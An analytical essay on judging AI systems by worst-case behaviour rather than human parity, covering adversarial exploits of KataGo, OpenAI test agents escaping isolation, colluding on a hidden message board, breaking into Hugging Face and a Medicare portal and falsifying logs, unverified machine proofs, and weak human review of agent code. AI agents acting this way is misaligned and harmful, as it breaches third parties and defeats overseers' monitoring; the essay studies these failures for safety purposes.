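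Other designs may help a little. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid of the older type of network and a transformer. Tseng and colleagues report that it is more robust against ring positions but still vulnerable. KataGo itself has since moved to stronger transformer networks, according to *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by the Go-analysis service AI Sensei. The tests by Tseng and colleagues ended with KataGo's May 2024 network, so they do not show whether the trick still works on the new ones, although the transformer program they built themselves was vulnerable.

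In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who had lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless at the game. He said this works even after giving the program nine handicap stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is one player's claim, and he may have had older networks in mind.

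### Average strength and worst-case behaviour

KataGo's ratings correctly measured how often it beats opponents who are trying to play well, and such opponents very rarely produce these rings. If, to invent a number, a dangerous ring appeared in one ordinary game in 10,000 and KataGo always lost when it did, fixing the fault would raise its win rate by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice in a match. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents therefore doesn't show how often it would lose to an attacker, who can make a ring appear in almost every game. In the risk formula used for cars (exposure × crash probability × severity), the attacker raises exposure from one in 10,000 to nearly one, and the other two terms were already high.

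Knowing how humans go wrong wouldn't have helped testers either. A tester looking for human failings might check whether KataGo plays greedily or misreads a complicated fight, but would have little reason to check whether it detects a large group running out of space, because beginners can do that. Wu knew that Go programs could misjudge rings, but nobody had known that an opponent could exploit this consistently. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals practiced with it, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the fault before them.

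A comparison with humans can still catch such faults if it applies to each decision instead of the average. Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over temporarily, would consistently and deliberately do substantially better. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, but the person gets no hindsight. All the programs they tested failed, since an amateur who took over at the right moment could defend against the attacks virtually every time. This standard is much stricter than the human-parity criterion because it rules out failures that a human would have avoided. It is also much harder to verify, because a single bad position is enough to fail a system and no amount of testing can prove that none exists. Nor can the test find errors that people would make as well.

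### Do people have blind spots too?

People also have blind spots that fraudsters exploit. And the contest was unfair to KataGo in one way, because the attacker trained for about a million games against an opponent that could not learn from its losses. Someone who could do that to a human champion would probably find weaknesses too.

But they would be very unlikely to find a way for a novice to win 97% of the time. The difference is even clearer after the first loss. A champion who lost a ring this way would work out what had happened and watch for it, and Tseng and colleagues note that it's easy to tell even novices how to defend. KataGo trained on examples of the trick for more than a year and still lost to slightly different rings.

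The objection is right that one strange weakness doesn't make a machine worse than people overall. The machine may still be the safer choice if its strange failures are rare enough in actual use. But somebody has to find out how rare they are, and a high average score in testing isn't enough to show that.

### What if nobody is trying to beat the system?

In most tasks, such as weather forecasting, no opponent is looking for weak points. Even KataGo's flaw barely matters to someone who uses it to review ordinary games. In these cases, average performance in tests is a good guide to performance in use, as long as conditions stay close to those in the tests.

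Conditions can also change without an attacker, as when Waymo's cars met lanes that road crews had closed. KataGo, too, blunders when nobody is attacking it. Wang and colleagues showed this with a position they built by hand, from which Black can always win by connecting two groups whenever White threatens to separate them. Each reply is easy, but Black has to get every one right over a long sequence. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time.

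Go should also have favoured the defender. A program that trains against itself gets constant practice against an opponent trained to win, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

Plenty of other software has opponents too. Some people who send email through a spam filter or claims to an insurer gain by fooling the system, and they have far more freedom than a Go player. A company that automates such work could train its own attacker before somebody else does. If that attacker found nothing, the company would have some reassurance, but only against the kinds of attack its attacker could discover. After nine rounds of attack and defence, the next attacker still won 81% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, though it was trained with less than 5% as much computing as KataGo.

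## OpenAI's agents in 2026: failures shared by many copies and discovered late

Every copy of KataGo has the same blind spot, but each loses only its own game. Copies of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model and software tools to carry out long tasks, can do damage together. In July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing, nearly all of them copies of one model, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI realised what had happened a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

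### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must break in using only that weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the scores would reflect the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days.

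Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They bypassed the isolation, found one another and set up an unauthorised message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were from the unsolved set.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available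 to the public with more safeguards.

By 13 July the agents had run their own code in 41 places in Hugging Face's production systems, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They were mostly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and could have got full marks by submitting them.

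Many of these agents recognised that they were breaking the rules, whereas KataGo doesn't recognise that its ring of stones is in danger. They wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it", while another refused to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

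### Why a test of one agent could not limit the harm

To apply the human-parity criterion here, a tester would compare one agent with one human security expert and ask which misbehaves more often. Suppose a company employs 1,200 such experts, and each independently has a 1% chance of serious misconduct in a given year. About 12 will offend that year. Now suppose the company replaces them with 1,200 copies of one program, which has a 1% chance of having a defect that makes every copy misbehave that year. There is then a 99% chance that no copy misbehaves and a 1% chance that all 1,200 do.

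| | Average number of offenders | Typical year | Chance of 30 or more offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 independent people | 12 | 5 to 20 | less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,200 copies with one possible defect | 12 | none | 1 in 100 |

The two workforces have the same average, so the copies meet the human-parity criterion. If the chance of the defect were only 0.1%, the copies would look ten times safer than people, but all 1,200 would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong together. Engineers call it common-cause failure when many units fail together because they share a defect. This is why a backup system protects better when its design differs from the main system's.

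The average number of offenders is not enough to judge the risk, because the harm also depends on how many offend at the same time and whether they cooperate. A company can deal with 12 offenders while the other 1,188 people keep working, but it can't do that when the whole workforce has gone wrong. Offenders who cooperate can also do things that none of them could do alone. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. They judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. A test of one agent would therefore have missed some of what the group could do, as well as the risk of many agents failing together.

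Real copies fall somewhere between the two rows of the table. They work on different tasks, and the same model can respond differently to the same situation. If *n* is the number of agents, *p* is each one's chance of misconduct and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, then the standard deviation of the number of offenders is

√( *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) )

If 1,200 agents each have a 1% chance of failing (*p* = 0.01), the standard deviation of the number of failures is 3.4 if they are independent (*ρ* = 0), 38 if their correlation is 0.1, and 119 if they always behave alike (*ρ* = 1). Testing one agent at a time can estimate *p* but not *ρ*.

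In July the agents' failures were correlated because the agents were in contact with each other, as well as because they shared training. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, fewer than 4% of the agents OpenAI launched took part in the attack. Over 90% of those already established on the message board took part. Testing agents in isolation would not have revealed this higher rate.

People also fail in groups, especially under shared pressure. The American bank Wells Fargo set sales targets that many staff found impossible to meet honestly, and later dismissed about 5,300 employees over accounts that customers had not asked for. So a comparison with humans could still be useful if it were between a group of agents and a whole organisation.

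Large human conspiracies tend to leak, because it takes only one person to report them. If each of 1,200 people had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody would is 0.99 to the power of 1,200, or about 1 in 170,000. Some Wells Fargo employees did complain, inside the bank and to journalists. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 agent transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

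### How long OpenAI took to notice

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had started more than two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open, and it tried to break through to the internet. Later that month other agents began leaving each other notes, and some got online. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around 26 May.

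On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using an internal system as a message board, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the system. The next day, investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the system and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new one.

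Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been at risk. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own infrastructure, which led it to discover a day later that its agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the moment of discovery as when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

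Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate knowing what the attack looked like. A faster alert also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they had an alert but let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

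### The Australian Medicare portal

The review that followed the Hugging Face attack uncovered an earlier break-in. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. When the site blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way around the block. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

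OpenAI discovered this in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, by emailing a public mailbox for security disclosures. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the delay after August by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts". The public found out on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too.

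The agent was doing a research assistant's job, so its conduct should be compared with a research assistant's, not a criminal's. Very few research assistants would break into a government website because it refused them a file. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", and it was minor compared with what criminals have done. Some aggregate statistics and file names are trivial next to the data hackers took in 2022 from Medibank, the country's largest health insurer, which included personal and health-claims data on about 9.7 million current and former customers.

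Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life, says that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a security test in May.

### What outcome monitoring would require

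In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that no test before release can cover everything an agent might do, because developers build agents to work out their own steps. (Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face.) They propose better human supervision while the agent works. Another option is outcome monitoring, or judging a system in use by the harm or benefit that follows. Waymo's crash tally, for example, depends on police records, compulsory crash reports and published mileage. Very little comparable data exists for general-purpose AI.

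**Someone has to notice the harm.** A crash leaves a damaged car, and a breast-screening programme can count the cancers that appear later. The victim of a break-in may not notice it, as the Medicare case shows. Hugging Face did notice, but it is a technology company with people who could investigate.

A developer's own logs help but are not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case they detected was a small experiment. The transcripts were also far too long for people to read in the time available, so the researchers gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but they can't rule it out. Using the same model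 as attacker and investigator risks another common-cause failure, because both may have the same blind spot.

OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched, so outsiders can't calculate what share misbehaved. They also can't tell whether a rise in incidents means that agents have become more dangerous or just that companies are running more of them.

The right unit for a failure rate is also unclear. A mile is a reasonable unit for cars, but one agent may run for a minute and another for several days. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when allowed to reason for longer, so a failure rate per run measured on short tasks would understate the danger of long ones.

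**Developers should be required to report safety incidents, as California and the EU already require.** Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

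Most of the Act's definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get past controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might meet the definition, but the Medicare break-in probably does not.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives them five days to file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act largely exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and OpenAI never intended to sell the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

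Both deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. Neither would have started during the weeks between 18 June and August when OpenAI didn't know about the Medicare break-in. Neither duty requires a company to tell the organisation its agent broke into, which is what angered the Australian government.

**An outsider has to be able to check the report.** Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment except free use of its models. OpenAI gave them more data when they asked, and they praise its openness. But the company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. Their investigation did not cover how well its safeguards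 and planned fixes work. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

METR wants future investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it, which it accepts could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* suggests that the law should compel companies to let investigators in after serious incidents, just as the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline invites it. Compulsion could make companies less forthcoming than OpenAI was, but a voluntary system reveals least about the companies with the most to hide.

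### Were these only misconfigured tests?

OpenAI's main defence is that the attack was an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents all at once. The agents also ran without the safeguards that customers get. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs OpenAI tested.

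This is a good reason not to treat the July figures as an estimate of what customers' agents do. It is also reasonable for developers to switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, because without such tests they would know less about the models they release.

But Hugging Face was not part of the test and never agreed to the risk. An acceptance criterion is normally used to decide whether a system may go into use, and here the harm happened before that decision arose. A car maker can do its most dangerous tests on a closed track. Agents that are good at breaking into computers need a test environment they can't break out of, and OpenAI's environment failed to contain them.

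The circumstances were also less unusual than OpenAI suggests. The first attempt in May involved a spreadsheet, and the Medicare agent was looking up statistics. Customers will often give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible because a link is broken or a file is missing. OpenAI itself says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every problem can be solved in the intended way.

Even a rate a hundred times lower can mean many attacks if customers run agents far more often than testers do. Most customers' tasks are much easier than ExploitGym, which should lower the rate further, but nobody outside OpenAI has the numbers to work out the total.

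The agents also share safeguards. If the same instructions and reviewing model protect every agent, one flaw in either can expose all the agents at once. OpenAI's experiments measured how much the safeguards lower the average rate of misbehaviour, but that average can be low even when there is a small chance that thousands of agents fail on the same day.

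## OpenAI's machine-written mathematics: results that experts struggle to check

In autumn 2026, OpenAI released proofs much faster than mathematicians could read them, and some were hard to follow even for experts in the relevant field. They were difficult to check even though a proof, with its whole argument on the page, should be easier to judge than an agent's behaviour.

### The Navier-Stokes proof

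The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, is whether the equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved they can. About 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced a 166-page manuscript.

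Mathematicians believe the result but have learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Mathematicians trust the result because OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Producing and checking that version took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

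OpenAI may not have fully understood the proof either. Its account linked the proof to a method that two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed. By October, several groups of experts who had studied the manuscript thought the proof used a different approach and that the resemblance might be superficial.

Experts also dispute whether OpenAI solved the right problem. Most want to know whether a fluid can blow up by itself, but OpenAI's proof applies a contrived external force. The official problem statement from 2000 allows such a force as option "C", so the proof seems eligible for the prize. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can never work without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago says the prize problem is settled but "the most important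 problem is unsolved".

### What Lean checks

Lean can't settle that dispute, because it only checks a proof against the statement that someone gives it. The process has three steps:

1. A person or an AI writes the theorem in Lean's language, with an exact definition of every term. This is the formal statement.
2. A person or an AI writes a formal proof, which must derive the statement from basic axioms and theorems already in Lean's library.
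3. A small core program checks every step against the rules of logic. If they all pass, the code "compiles". Users also check that the proof contains no extra axioms and no "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing step.

Successful compilation is extremely strong evidence that the formal proof establishes the formal statement, because the core program that checks the proof is small and works the same way whoever wrote it. But it doesn't show that the formal statement means what the author intended, or that the formal proof follows the argument in the accompanying paper.

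*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of a statement that goes wrong when written in Lean. It defines *n* as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every natural number equals itself plus 0. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so the code sets *n* to 0 without an error. Lean will then accept theorems about *n*, even though the original definition made no sense.

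Their example of a mismatched proof uses the function *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, based on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) is 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), instead, and the code compiled. Someone who knew only that the code compiled might conclude that the original proof was sound.

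This can easily happen when an AI revises its translation until Lean accepts it. Any valid proof ends the process, so if the written argument contains an error, the AI can succeed only by finding a different argument.

### Two versions of the same proof

The Navier-Stokes manuscript and its Lean code also differ. One of the manuscript's intermediate results limits the size of a quantity and its first *m* derivatives, which measure how fast it changes. Bastounis and colleagues compare it with the closest theorem they found in the code:

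- manuscript: size of output (*m* derivatives) ≤ constant × size of input (*m* + 4 derivatives)
- Lean code: size of output (*m* derivatives) ≤ constant × size of input (*m* + 5 derivatives)

The Lean version needs control of one more derivative of the input, so it proves a weaker result than the manuscript claims. In a second example, about pressure in the fluid, the Lean version and the manuscript differ in both the limit and the argument for it. The manuscript relies on a theorem it cites, while the Lean code uses other tools instead.

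When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage, it identified the discrepancy in a little over three minutes. AI can therefore help with this kind of checking, but the researchers describe confirming the examples by hand as delicate and very time-consuming. Relying on one OpenAI model to check another also risks a common-cause failure, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

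OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. That explanation is reasonable and wouldn't threaten the theorem. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and his team doesn't claim that the manuscript is wrong. But people are trying to learn from the manuscript, and the Lean code doesn't guarantee the manuscript's intermediate results, so a mathematician who wants to reuse one still has to check it.

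Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a mathematical passage has a faithful translation into Lean. That result concerns every possible passage, and there's no reason to think people could always tell either, so it is less worrying than their account of a failed project at Meta. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. It claimed to have covered 56% of the target statements in one of them, but a Lean user who looked through the results couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly with other AI systems.

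### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by the same model, in 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science.

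OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but other reports credit outside experts.

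Most of the checking remains to be done. Late in November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, citing OpenAI's repository. OpenAI calls the manuscripts "raw research data" and accepts that some of the results without a Lean proof may be wrong. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The writing also varies in quality, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him.

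One of the results proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. It would simplify the work of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London. But nobody had verified the proof by late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), and Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood it. He has to decide whether to build on the result before anyone has verified or explained it.

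Experts can miss a manuscript's strengths as well as its errors. In December, outside researchers including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that one of OpenAI's published proofs, about the limits of certain computer circuits, also solves a harder problem than the one the model was given.

### Why nobody can count the errors

A human-parity test for mathematics might require AI-written papers to contain no more errors than published human ones. OpenAI's batch looks good based on the errors found so far, but hardly anyone had read the papers when those errors were counted. The company withdrew 0.4% of the manuscripts within a day, and the total withdrawn or revised in the first few days was 2.4%.

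The human error rate is uncertain too. Mathematicians often discover an error in a published paper only when they try to build on it, so nobody has a good estimate of how many published papers are wrong. Referees have usually read those papers, so unreviewed human drafts might be a fairer comparison for raw research data, but their error rate is even harder to find out.

Carefully reviewing all 722 manuscripts would take far too long. If each review took a specialist one month, a figure assumed here for illustration, the total would be about 60 years of work, and only a few people may be qualified to review any particular manuscript. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. At a month each, reviewing the other six would take him half a year.

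A regulator wouldn't need to have every manuscript read, though. A random sample of 60 would give a rough error rate if reviewers could reach a verdict on each one. Suppose they find that 30 are sound and 6 are wrong, and they can't follow the other 24. The error rate in the sample could then be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Leaving out the 24 would give about 17%, but that figure could be too low, because the manuscripts reviewers can't follow may well be the most likely to contain errors.

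The comparison with published papers also depends on someone understanding the argument. If a referee gets stuck on a paper written by a person, the author can usually explain the difficult step, and if the author can't, the referee has reason to doubt the argument. OpenAI has not released its model or published its prompts, so an outside referee can't question the model or repeat its work.

Even a small rate of convincing but wrong proofs matters a lot when a company tries thousands of hard problems and publishes only the apparent successes. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Suppose the model solved 400 of them and, on 1% of the other 3,600, produced a wrong proof that nobody caught. Then 36 of the 436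 published results, or about 8%, would be false. At a rate of 5%, the share would be 31%. The number solved and the error rates are invented, but the example shows why Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model could not solve.

### When a program can replace the reviewer

Lean would catch all 36 of those false results if OpenAI had to supply a formal proof of each one and the formal statements were right. That is why machine checking can replace human judgement better in mathematics than in any other field. Once a theorem has a formal proof that Lean accepts, a reader only has to check the statement and its definitions, which are often much shorter than the proof. This is true however quickly the AI produces proofs, and even if nobody can follow them.

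A comparison with human error rates then becomes unnecessary. A proof that compiles is better evidence than a referee's approval, because referees get tired and skip steps that look routine. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. If journals or companies made that a rule, and had a person read every formal statement, they would have a test that still worked once AI became better than people. The rule would delay some true and useful results, but mathematicians can usually wait for them.

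The Riemann hypothesis may show how well this can work. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to prove this 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and published the proof in Lean. The claim was still being evaluated late that month, but some members of the Lean community already had full confidence in it, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026). The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and Lean's library already contained a human-written formal version, so experts had little to argue about. By contrast, Kim had been waiting since October for someone to verify the Hodge proof.

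Other problems are much harder to state. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month while they assessed it. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, observes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessment of the Yang-Mills material mainly checks that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. Proof checkers can't detect whether an announcement exaggerates a result, and Woit argues that the written claims fall well short of OpenAI's announcement. For example, OpenAI described part of the manuscript as a completion of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles, but Woit points out that it leaves out the Higgs field, an essential part of that theory.

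Formal proofs also don't always give mathematicians the understanding they want. Ana Caraiani, Kim's supervisor at Imperial College London, says it is important to know why a result is true as well as whether it is true. Losing that understanding is bad for mathematics, but a safety rule could reasonably be written without requiring it, because an engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true and can use it without knowing the proof.

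Most other fields have no exact definition of correctness and no program that can check for it. Nobody can write a theorem saying that a treatment suits a particular patient or that a company's strategy is wise. Software comes closest, since programmers can prove that a program meets a written specification. But most software has no complete specification, so people still review AI-written code and can miss its faults.

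Other users of AI are also less able than mathematicians to wait for verification. A wrong theorem rarely hurts anyone straight away, and mathematicians can avoid relying on it until someone has checked it. A hospital that asks an AI for a diagnosis usually needs to act on the answer soon.

Even a perfect check of an agent's answer is not enough, because the agent can do harm while obtaining it. A program that confirmed every figure OpenAI's agent collected about Australian Medicare spending would not have revealed that the agent had broken into a government website.

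## Reviewing coding agents, and checks that need no human answer

Programmers who use a coding agent rarely have a formal proof to check. They read the code, run some tests and decide whether to accept it. In 2026 several teams measured how well people review an AI's work. Reviewers missed many errors and were often confident about work they should have rejected.

### Hidden bugs and confident reviewers

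In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. An AI agent wrote the code, which was correct in two tasks and visibly broken in two. In the other two, the researchers had planted a bug that the automatic tests would not catch. Participants had to run those tests but knew they covered only basic functions. They could also read and edit the code, try it on their own inputs, or question the agent.

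Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden bugs. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, so an employer couldn't use a reviewer's confidence to decide which code needs a second look.

Most of them had done some checking, as this breakdown shows:

| Stage of review | Cases, out of 71 |
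|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the bug | 35 |
| Recognised the bug | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two bugs without going through every stage. The largest drop is between checking something and checking the right thing. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example that came with the task might not show this. Entering a $20 charge and a $20 refund would, because the balance should be zero. Some participants just asked the agent to check its own code.

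Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden bugs and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent nearly eleven minutes on tasks where they fixed the bug and under six where they didn't, so careful review uses up some of the time that the agent saves.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of hidden bugs they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the rise. In ordinary work, nobody tells reviewers about a hidden bug they approved, at least until it causes trouble. An obvious failure also seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 result comes from only six people.

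Professionals working on their own software might do better than these participants, one of whom said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. But the high rate of faults made review easier than it is in practice. Two thirds of the tasks contained a fault, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent is nearly always right.

### A better display

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers just need better tools, with an agent that answers questions by using a web browser. Each of its three studies involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

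In the first, participants used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the questions differed between summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

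For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display that linked each item to the evidence for it. They then compared it with the old display, using questions that the agent had answered wrongly half the time:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
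| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain in accuracy came from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one. The new display saved time, but it also made people more confident in answers they should have rejected.

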